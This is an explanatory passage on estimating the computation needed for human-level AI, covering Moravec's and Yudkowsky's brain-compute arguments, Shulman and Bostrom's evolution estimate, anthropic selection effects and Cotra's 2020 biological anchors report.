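Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, in a brain that performs about 10^13 operations a second, so engineers, who can plan, shouldn't need much more computing power than that. This is a stronger defence than the claim that intelligence simply appears once a computer is fast enough. The real Moravec argued similarly in the peer commentary that if Darwinian trial and error found a path of small improvements, human engineers can find one too, especially as they can look at how animals solved the same problems.

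Yudkowsky replies that if this were true, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Moravec himself estimates that a housefly's roughly 100,000 neurons are equivalent to about 10^8 instructions per second. If a spider needs something similar, a supercomputer running at 10^13 instructions per second has 100,000 times the computing power needed to match one.

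Moravec could answer that nobody was going to use a supercomputer to imitate a spider. His forecasts for robots avoid this problem because they concern machines that people could afford. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) forecast that between about 2000 and 2010, robots with 10^9 operations per second would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile, and that they would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. By 2004 his company was building vehicles with that much computing on board, which by his revised scale was about the brainpower of a guppy. The vehicles could find their way around by sight, but no robot of 2010 could do the range of household work he had described.

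This is good evidence that competence does not quickly follow from hardware, but weaker evidence against Moravec's longer dates. Engineers with a small animal's estimated computing power did not give robots a small animal's abilities within a few years, but we can't infer from this how many years it takes. Powered flight was also delayed after engines became light enough, because inventors still had to learn how to control the aircraft.

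Moravec's argument about the past is stronger. When another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, objected that AI needs more than speed, Moravec asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, but he estimated that it had a hundred million times the computing power of early AI computers. On this view, no amount of clever programming could have given those computers human intelligence.

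### Is the brain a lower limit?

The mouse argument assumes that a machine can't match a brain using vastly less computation. Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI and his adviser at Stanford, argued that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Those computers ran at about 10^6 operations per second, and Moravec's estimate for the brain is 10^14, so McCarthy's view implies a conversion factor of about one in a hundred million, given the right ideas.

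Yudkowsky doesn't name a figure, but he is confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. His first argument is that some tasks should take far fewer operations on a fast serial machine. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in a fraction of a second can take at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A computer that performs 1,000 steps one after another can reproduce 1,000 simultaneous steps, but simultaneous steps often can't reproduce sequential ones, because a later step may depend on the result of an earlier one.

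Noise creates a similar imbalance. A computer's precise parts can easily simulate imprecise ones, but a brain needs many unreliable synapses to do exact arithmetic that a few transistors could do.

These arguments make it likely that the brain is not a strict lower limit on the computation needed for human-level AI. They are less useful for forecasting, because the first people to build such an AI may be nothing like the ideal designer Yudkowsky has in mind. He accepts that the first such machine could use more computation than a brain or less. His argument concerns the conversion factor that perfect knowledge would allow, but the forecast date depends on the conversion factor people have when they first succeed.

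Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. Each time a neuron sends a signal, it has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane, and he estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If evolution left ancient neurons this wasteful, he thinks it very unlikely to have perfected the much newer software of general intelligence.

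The half-million figure depends on the estimate of how much the brain computes. Landauer's limit allows 7 × 10^21 bits a second, and dividing that by half a million gives about 10^16 operations a second, close to Kurzweil's estimate. With Moravec's estimate of 10^13, the brain would be 700 million times less efficient than the limit.

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argues in a 2022 essay on brain efficiency that Landauer's limit is the wrong standard for a working computer. An operation that is both fast and reliable uses many times the minimum energy, and moving signals along wires takes energy too. Allowing for both, he finds the brain close to the practical limits for hardware of its kind, perhaps within a factor of ten. Christiano's comparison is consistent with this, as it put a graphics chip one to two orders of magnitude behind the brain in operations per watt, but it also assumes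 a figure for the brain's computation.

Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree about physics, but even if Cannell is right about energy, a machine might still need fewer operations than a brain, because the number of operations a task needs depends on the algorithm and not on how much energy the hardware uses per operation. To set a lower limit on computation, Cannell would have to show that the brain's algorithms are efficient as well as its hardware. Yudkowsky's argument has a similar weakness, since waste in the ion pumps is only indirect evidence of waste in the algorithms.

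An efficient brain also doesn't imply a late date for human-level AI, because engineers don't have to keep a machine within the brain's 20 watts. A one-megawatt computer centre has enough power for 50,000 brains, so it could run even a machine that used 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work. Cannell's limit would mainly affect the cost of running such a machine.

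## Counting the computation of biological evolution

Moravec estimated how many "survival experiments" evolution had needed, but not how much computation they took. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that a computer would have to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to repeat the evolution of animal nervous systems in a single year. The low end appears to be a slip, because the inputs they list give about 10^34 FLOP/s.

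Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that people draw from evolution. The argument from problem difficulty, which Moravec made, is that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers probably can too. This argument doesn't estimate how much computation they would need. It also depends on an independent reason to be confident in engineers' abilities, and anyone who is confident enough doesn't need evolution as evidence.

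A genetic algorithm is a program that varies a population of candidate designs, tests them and breeds from the best. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that if natural selection could produce a human mind, a genetic algorithm with as much computation might do so too. A forecaster can then ask when people will have that much computation.

### Replaying a billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom start counting at the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. They leave out the world's 5 × 10^30 or so bacteria and similar microbes because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. They then count about 10^19 insects. If each has the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, the total is 10^24 neurons. Multiplying by ten to include small crustaceans, birds, mammals and other animals gives 10^25. Humans add very little to this total, since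 before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons among them.

To replay a billion years in one, a computer has to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than they lived:

required speed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × cost per neuron

The computation per neuron is the number of FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. It depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. The table shows the calculation for each value that Shulman and Bostrom list.

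| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many separate compartments per neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

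The bottom row matches Shulman and Bostrom's 10^44, but the top row differs from their 10^31. That figure would mean simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second. They may have twice subtracted the three orders of magnitude for the models that need the least computation.

The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to improve by a factor of ten. At that pace, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s would take 100 years, so the conclusion was only barely true. Reaching the corrected low end would take 121 years, and reaching the high end would take 188.

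### Cotra's count, and why it comes out close

The speeds depend on the choice of a one-year run, but the totals in the last column don't. They can be set beside the total in Cotra's report, which is 10^41 FLOP. She took nematodes, a group of tiny worms, as the typical animal of the past:

10^21 nematodes × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

For the time, she rounded the roughly 600 million years since animals split off from other complex life. The figure of 10^4 FLOP/s is a little over one operation a second for each of the roughly 7,500 connections in the nervous system of *C. elegans*, the most studied nematode.

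This total is close to the lowest in the table, partly by coincidence. The worms in Cotra's estimate perform 10^25 operations a second in total, while the animals in Shulman and Bostrom's have 10^25 neurons. The two figures match only at about one FLOP/s per neuron. *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's assumption comes to about 30 FLOP/s per neuron, and at that rate Shulman and Bostrom's animals would have performed about 10^43 FLOP. Moravec's estimate for a housefly implies 1,000 operations a second per neuron, which would raise the total to 3 × 10^44.

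Nematodes outnumber insects by about a hundred to one, but they don't necessarily have more neurons in total. At 300 each, they have about 3 × 10^23, against 10^24 for insects. The insect total is based on the fruit fly's brain, which Shulman and Bostrom chose to be on the high side, and they note that most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. With 3,000 each, insects would have a tenth as many neurons as nematodes. Cotra also considered humans. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 operations a second, nearly as many as all the nematodes, but there have been billions of humans for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

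*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a forum post about Cotra's report, gives 10^45 FLOP as a safe upper bound on evolution's computation. This is not Cotra's figure. The post's author calculated a total from the energy the Earth can radiate and Landauer's limit on erasing bits, then reduced it by many orders of magnitude because brains use far more energy than that limit and account for little of the Earth's total. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt refined this method in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) and got 1.8 × 10^40 FLOP. If available computation grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it would take about nine and a half years to get from the lower total to the higher one.

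### The environment and the DNA

All these totals cover only nervous systems. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that animals evolved in a physically realistic environment, which a computer repeating the process would also have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom concede that a simulation accurate down to the particles would be utterly infeasible. Building robots and letting them compete in the real world would not help either, since they would live at the speed of real animals and might need millions of years.

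They doubt that so much realism is necessary. Much AI research already uses abstract settings such as games and mathematical proofs, and a world designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of the natural one. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter imagines an AI playing fairly simple games for a very long time. Another considers how detailed a physical simulation could be if it used as much computation as the nervous systems. Spreading 10^25 FLOP per simulated second over the Earth's surface gives about 2 × 10^10 for each square metre. A plot ten metres by ten would get 2 × 10^12, which the commenter thinks is probably enough for detailed physics.

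There are 10^21 nematodes, or two million per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the total computation to include the environment would provide 10,000 operations a second for each worm's surroundings. This might be enough to run a simple game, but not to simulate soil. Simulating the environment could therefore double the total or multiply it by almost any factor, depending on how much of the natural world a mind needs in order to evolve.

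Counting DNA gives a far larger number. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the DNA in all living things at 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. Cells transcribe DNA (copy it into RNA) at about 30 letters a second. If every cell transcribed all its DNA at once, and each letter copied counted as one operation, life would perform about 10^39 operations a second, or around 5 × 10^55 in a billion years. Animals hold less than 1% of the DNA, but their share alone would be about a trillion times the operations per second that Cotra assigns to nervous systems.

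There are several reasons not to treat this as a rival estimate. Copying a letter of DNA isn't a FLOP. Landenmark and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of the world's DNA is being transcribed at a given moment. Even actively growing laboratory bacteria transcribe only about a quarter of their genes, and the share in nature is probably much lower. Most importantly, nearly all this activity keeps cells running, and an engineer trying to build a mind doesn't need cells. Cotra does take a milder version of the point seriously. For early animals with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system, and this is one reason she gives for not lowering her total.

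### How evolution uses its computation

Very little of the computation in these totals contributes to a search for intelligence. A nematode that lives for two weeks performs about 10^10 FLOP by Cotra's figures, nearly all of it to find food and stay alive. Natural selection responds only to how many surviving offspring the worm leaves, which depends heavily on luck. A human brain running for 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP, and it too affects evolution through the number of surviving children.

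Most of what an animal learns dies with it, though humans teach their children and wild crows pass on ways of using tools. Offspring inherit a genome, which in humans holds about 750 megabytes, and have to learn about the world for themselves. When engineers train an AI model, by contrast, each adjustment stays in the model and the next attempt builds on it. Dividing 10^41 FLOP by the six billion bits in a human genome gives more than 10^31 FLOP per bit, and many of those bits have nothing to do with the brain.

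Natural selection also doesn't favour intelligence in particular. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so cleverer animals may leave fewer offspring. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from its ability to learn. Much of the selection acts on unrelated traits, as when immune systems and parasites evolve against each other. Selection also keeps removing the same lethal mutations as they recur. A species can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer would notice the problem and try something different.

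Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, so nothing keeps them near the size that would produce intelligence with the least computation. She thinks they were probably far larger. An engineer could use smaller populations and test candidates directly on the abilities that matter. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such a test might take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life.

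### Saving 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude

Shulman and Bostrom expect that an engineer who avoided all this would reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but they find no basis for a specific number, writing that "the efficiency savings could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The conversion factor C in the general formula could therefore be 10^-5, 10^-10 or 10^-25.

The next table shows how this changes the date. The dates are for a one-year run on the fastest supercomputer, assuming that the fastest supercomputer improves tenfold every 6.7 years, starting from the K computer in 2012.

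| Saving in orders of magnitude | Wait if a replay needs 10^34 FLOP/s | Wait if a replay needs 10^44 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 years | 188 years |
| 5 | 87 years | 154 years |
| 10 | 54 years | 121 years |
| 25 | Affordable 47 years earlier | 20 years |

With these savings, the forecast date could be anywhere from 1965 to 2166. Faster growth narrows the range, but not enough to make it useful. Even at half an order of magnitude a year, the forecast dates for savings of 5 and 25 orders of magnitude are 40 years apart.

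The low end of the range can be ruled out. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off the lowest total leaves 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which the graphics card from the previous section could perform in about ten minutes. AI developers have used vastly more than that on single models without getting a human mind. Taking 25 orders off the highest total leaves 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is not so clearly too low. The two uncertainties also overlap. The highest total assumes that a simulation must reproduce each neuron in great detail, so leaving out that detail is one of the savings. A forecaster who starts from the neuron model that needs the least computation has already counted that saving and shouldn't subtract it again.

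Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings are large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to work. They fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, which gives no date.

### Is the total an upper bound?

Forecasters might be able to use the total to estimate how much computation would be enough, even if they can't use it to predict a date. Shulman and Bostrom call their total an upper bound because, if repeating evolution would produce a human mind, people with enough computation to repeat it would need no better method, and any better method would only reduce the computation required.

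Cotra treats her total as what might be called a soft upper bound, an amount that would probably suffice. She gives about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She could see someone defending 75%, but not 50% or less. (In her combined forecast, the hypothesis that the requirement is actually near this total gets a small weight.)

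Part of her case rests on AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, about what all the animals on Earth perform in a small fraction of a second. If machines needed as much computation as evolution for the same result, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. The comparison is loose, since AlphaStar plays one game and can't do most of what a jellyfish does. Still, it is good evidence that the conversion factor is far below one for some abilities.

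Cotra believed that engineers could improve on evolution, but she left her central estimate for this hypothesis at the full 10^41. She did so because she had spent less time on it than on her other hypotheses, she might have left out some computation, such as that of DNA, and some researchers would say that even evolution's total is too small. She calls the decision "an easy fudge". The estimate therefore includes a deliberate allowance for whatever the count missed, but she chose the size of that allowance for convenience.

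Even if evolution's total computation is a correct upper bound on what AI needs, it is of little use for forecasting a date, because the true requirement could be 5 or 20 orders of magnitude lower. One commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* objects that a theory based on evolution's total can't explain how well AI has done with so little computation. The post's author replies, fairly, that the total is only meant as a limit. Yudkowsky rejects the figure altogether as a guide to what a machine will need.

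The bound also depends on the assumption that evolution would be likely to succeed again given the same resources. We can't test this assumption by counting more accurately.

### Every observer finds that evolution succeeded

The evolution of human-level intelligence on Earth may provide almost no evidence of how likely it was. Whether such intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000, anyone who looks into the history of their own planet will find that it evolved there, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only cases that produced observers can be observed.

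Shulman compares intelligence with sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, the slides for a talk. Bats and dolphins navigate by echoes, and we can sensibly conclude that sonar isn't absurdly hard to evolve, since observers could easily have lived on a planet without it. The same conclusion about intelligence is suspect, because observers exist only where intelligence has evolved. If success took a million planets on average, then 10^41 FLOP is the computation used in one lucky attempt, and an engineer who repeats it should expect to fail.

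How much to worry about this depends on an unsettled question in probability theory, and Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading answers. In their example, a fair coin decides how many people exist. Heads creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and tails creates 1,000, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people, who knows all this, finds that she is in room 7 and must judge which way the coin landed.

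Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the people who actually exist. Before seeing her room number, she has no reason to favour heads or tails. Everyone in the heads world has a number up to 10, but only 1% of people in the tails world do, so seeing a number in that range makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

If she also accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA), her existence is evidence for a world with many people. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so she should start out thinking it 100 times as likely. Seeing the room number cancels this out, leaving her at even odds.

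The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Under SSA, if the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whether that outcome is common or rare. The mere fact that humans evolved is then no evidence of how common it is, and a forecaster has to look for other clues.

Under SIA, a universe where intelligence evolves easily is far more probable because it contains far more observers. If the alternative is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, SIA multiplies the odds of easy evolution by about 10^1000, which would overwhelm any evidence biologists could find. Shulman and Bostrom write that someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion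 to one.

Humans appeared late in the Earth's history and see no aliens. Observers with that experience would be rare if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, so SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. It allows intelligence to evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system. SIA does rule out extreme rarity, but a forecaster who multiplies evolution's total computation by the number of planets needed could still have to add several orders of magnitude.

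Many people will find it hard to accept such a strong conclusion based on almost no evidence. SIA has other consequences at least as odd. For example, anyone who starts with even a tiny probability that the universe contains infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on SIA needs clues from the history of life.

### What crows and octopuses rule out

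The best clues are abilities that evolved more than once. The selection effect guarantees that each step towards humans happened at least once among human ancestors, but not that anything similar happened on other branches of the tree of life.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are a third case. If complex learning were extremely unlikely to evolve from a simple nervous system, it would be very surprising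 for it to have evolved several times on one planet.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls these animals unbiased evidence. That is right for the stretch of evolution they cover, but Shulman and Bostrom identify several places where luck could still hide:

- Nervous systems, which evolved only once by their account, could have been arbitrarily hard to produce.
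- The common ancestor could have had some inconspicuous feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, for example, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.
- The brains of crows and octopuses may be impressive without being the kind that can be scaled up to a human mind, much as a chess program can't be extended into a general intelligence.
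- The last step, from an animal as clever as a crow to a human, could have been the hard one.

The fact that no other living species has reached the human level is weak evidence for the last possibility, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and no other hominids survive.

### What the timing shows

The dates of evolutionary events also give evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, until the Sun grows too hot. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from such figures that intelligence is probably rare. The typical time it takes to evolve could be anything from a few million years to far longer than a planet stays habitable. If it were very short, observers would usually appear early in a planet's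 history, and humans didn't. It would be a coincidence if it were about as long as a planet stays habitable. The remaining possibility is that it is far longer, so most planets never produce intelligence.

Hanson extended this argument with an example in which someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the public only hears about people who succeed. In the successful attempts, all the difficult locks seem to take about the same time, even if one would normally take ten hours and another a million years. An observer therefore can't tell from the successes how hard each difficult lock was, but can estimate roughly how many there were, because the time left over is typically about as long as the time spent on each one.

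In evolution, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the whole habitable life of the planet. With n hard steps in sequence, the chance of finishing by time t, among planets that finish by time T, is about (t/T)^n. For the Earth, t/T is 4.5/5.6, or about 0.8, so the chance of finishing as early as humans did is about 80% with one hard step and 52% with three. For seven, Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's figure of 21%. For 100, it is about three in ten billion. The record therefore fits a few hard steps well, but not hundreds.

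The model also makes it unlikely that many hard steps came near the end. Humans and chimpanzees last shared a common ancestor about 6 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last of them produced humans, the chance that another fell in those 6 million years is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore allow at most one hard step in that period.

Even one lucky step in evolution may make its computation a poor guide to how much engineers would need. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that finding a program for general intelligence may be so hard that no realistic amount of computation would do it. Evolution would then have succeeded only by luck, which any observers would find in their own past because they wouldn't exist without it. In the essay's hypothetical example, a mind has an easy module, which ordinary selection can improve,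 and a hard module, which appeared by chance in a chimp-like ancestor. Selection then quickly adapted the easy module to the hard one. On this view, engineers would have to copy the brain because they couldn't expect to repeat the luck.

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* replies that the change from apes to humans was too quick to have been a hard step. But a hard step can happen suddenly after a long wait, so how long the conditions for it had been in place matters more than how fast it happened. If the step needed hands, which the LessWrong essay dates to about 100 million years ago, the wait was short compared with the 600 million years or more that the essay estimates remained, but luck could still explain it.

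The essay's larger claim, that the search is intractable, rests on analogies with hard problems in computer science, which its author admits are "handwaving". So the timing is consistent with an enormously difficult last step but is not evidence for one.

### How much to add for luck

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* estimates how much accounting for luck would raise the total computation. Hanson's model of how far apart expanding civilisations should arise implies about one such civilisation per 10^20 planets. Taken at face value, this gives a planet a one in 10^20 chance of producing one in about ten billion years. Simulating 10^20 planets would multiply the computation by 10^20, but one longer simulation would need far less, because the chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available. With ten steps, 100 times as much time multiplies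 the chance by 100^10, or 10^20. The correction therefore raises Cotra's 10^41 only to 10^43. If available computation grows by half an order of magnitude a year, that delays the forecast by four years.

In general, the correction for n hard steps is about 20/n orders of magnitude. Seven steps would add about three orders of magnitude, two would add ten and one would add 20. Hanson's later estimate is ten steps. That is more than he favoured in his earlier analysis, and the formula above gives a planet with ten hard steps only an 11% chance of finishing as early as the Earth did. The timing evidence is reassuring because it suggests there were few hard steps, but with fewer steps it takes more computation to make up for the luck.

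The 10^20 figure is much less certain than the arithmetic. As the post's author admits, an infinite universe would contain observers however rare success was. If the chance were one in 10^1000, even ten hard steps would add 100 orders of magnitude, and the total would be too large to be a useful bound on anything people could build. SIA all but excludes this case, while SSA allows it but leaves fewer points in evolution where such improbable steps could have occurred.

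The correction for evolutionary luck depends on where the luck occurred as much as on how much there was. If the hard steps were the origin of life and the first complex cells, a count that starts with nervous systems needs no correction, because engineers don't have to repeat those steps. If early neurons were a lucky find, the correction depends on whether artificial neurons have copied what made them special. Only luck after that point would raise the computation an engineer needs by the full amount. Intelligence evolved separately in octopuses and crows, which limits such luck mostly to some hidden feature of early brains or to the last step before humans.

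## The 2020 biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy combined six estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The smallest is the computation one human brain performs while growing up, and the largest, 17 orders of magnitude greater, is evolution's total computation. Cotra gave each estimate a probability of being roughly right, then projected when a developer could afford that much computation. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) reports her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

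Cotra defined a transformative model as one that would raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She thought several systems together were more likely to have this effect, but she assumed that a developer would train one model in a single enormous run because the cost of that is easier to estimate. She released the report as a draft and warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that the numbers were "very much in flux".

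The table lists the six estimates, which she calls biological anchors. If an anchor is the right one, the true requirement is as likely to be above its median as below it.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Speed of the brain, with training examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
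| Genome | Speed of the brain and size of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Speed of the brain, with examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Speed of the brain, with examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement is larger than evolution's total | | 10% |

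### Deriving the medium-horizon anchor

The three horizon anchors, which hold almost two thirds of the weight, concern an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Cotra estimates the computation needed to train one as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs. H, the horizon, is the number of subjective seconds in one example, so the model uses F × H computation per example.

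Her value for F is 10^16, ten times her figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain.

Cotra estimated the number of parameters from F. Neural networks of the time performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. Cotra thought a model could keep up with a person by running between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, since people read about four words a second and the fastest react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, so a model with an F of 10^16 would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

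For the number of examples, she drew on machine learning theory and on how the data needs of existing models had grown with their size. Her central values were 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α:

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10^14 examples

This is about two examples per parameter. Because α is below one, a model with ten times as many parameters needs only about six times as many examples.

The middle of the medium range for H is 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. One example therefore costs 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, and the whole run costs

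3.2 × 10^20 × 6.5 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra's median is 3 × 10^34, about a seventh of this. She combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying their central values, so the two figures needn't match exactly. Multiplying the central values also overshoots her medians for the other horizons, by a factor of about 20 for the short horizon and about 2 for the long one. At the growth rates she assumed, a factor of seven moves the forecast date by two or three years.

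### How long does one example last?

Of the report's inputs, Cotra was least sure about the horizon, which is roughly how long a model has to run before the training procedure can detect whether a small change made it better or worse. A model learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback after every word, while one learning to run a company might have to wait years for it.

Cotra considered any value of H from one second to 32 years plausible and divided this range into three parts. Short horizons run up to 17 minutes, medium ones up to about 12 days and long ones up to 32 years. Each part spans a factor of 1,000, and the formula multiplies by H, so each step up requires about 1,000 times as much training compute.

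Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game *Dota 2*, practised for 7,000 years of game time, while human professionals need a few years. A transformative model would probably need to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person does. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a learning procedure by hand. She thought they would more likely use ordinary training to find a model that is itself good at learning, which is called meta-learning.

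Evolution did something similar when it produced brains that learn, but it could compare slightly different brains only once a generation, which took months or years for many animals. If engineers have to select for the ability to learn, they may need examples of similar length.

In 2020, no model could learn an unfamiliar video game in a few hours, as people do. Cotra estimated what it would cost to train one that could, assuming that it needed a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size and a horizon of one hour. Her formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had spent that much on it, so the missing ability was not evidence against her view that meta-learning could work.

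Human trainers could also shorten the horizon by rewarding a model for steps that they expect to pay off later, just as adults praise children for brushing their teeth long before the benefits appear. Developers could break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on those. Some skills also carry over to longer tasks without further training, just as someone who understands addition can add numbers of any length. A *Dota 2* game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five trained with a horizon of about two minutes. Its superb short-range tactics made up for its mediocre overall strategy.

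Even a small share of long examples can account for most of the training compute, though. If 1% of examples last a year, the average is at least 3.65 days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fraction q of the examples last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case, and nobody knew which value of q was closer to the truth.

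Cotra initially leaned towards long horizons but ended up very uncertain. She gave the medium range the most weight because she thought the shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, and less plausibly by five or six.

### A lifetime, a genome and the whole of evolution

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds), about as long as a newborn takes to become a worker at peak productivity. This is only about ten times the computation that went into AlphaStar, and it would have cost about $10 million in 2020.

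Cotra thought the lifetime anchor's figure of 10^24 FLOP was far too low for a machine and raised it to 10^27. Because nobody had built a transformative model yet, she then ruled out any requirement below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar. She also partly discounted values up to 10^27, reasoning that a company would have spent the money if it expected such a large return. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and moved its median to 10^28. It also removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and hardly affected the others.

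Cotra still gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight. It could be right if a model far smaller than a brain, trained on short examples, were enough, or if researchers soon found a way to make a large model learn as efficiently as a baby. She considered both unlikely.

The genome anchor comes from the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains. Genomes are much smaller and contain instructions for growing a brain. If a model needed only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5 × 10^8), it would need about 30,000 times fewer training examples than a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters. Each example would be long, because a genome is tested over a lifetime, so Cotra used horizons of one to 32 years. The resulting median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, about 30,000 times lower than the long-horizon anchor's.

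In such a model, each parameter would account for more than ten million operations a second, compared with about 30 in an ordinary network. Cotra doubted that researchers could design one soon. She also pointed out that if genome size determined the cost of meta-learning, training a model to learn new video games would have cost less than $3 million, and somebody would probably have done it. Alexander adds that genome size is a poor guide to ability, since the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours. Cotra kept the anchor mainly because the genome might indicate how much a network has to learn from long examples, even if it learns everything else from short ones.

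The evolution anchor uses the 10^41 FLOP that she counted for all nervous systems, without an adjustment.

Cotra assigned the weights cumulatively. She gave a 90% chance that evolution's total compute would suffice, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be enough. Of that 80%, she gave 35 percentage points to the three anchors with the smallest compute requirements and split the rest between medium and long horizons. She could see how someone might lower the 80% to a probability of one third. Most of the probability would then go to the evolution anchor or to even larger requirements, and the median date would be well after 2052.

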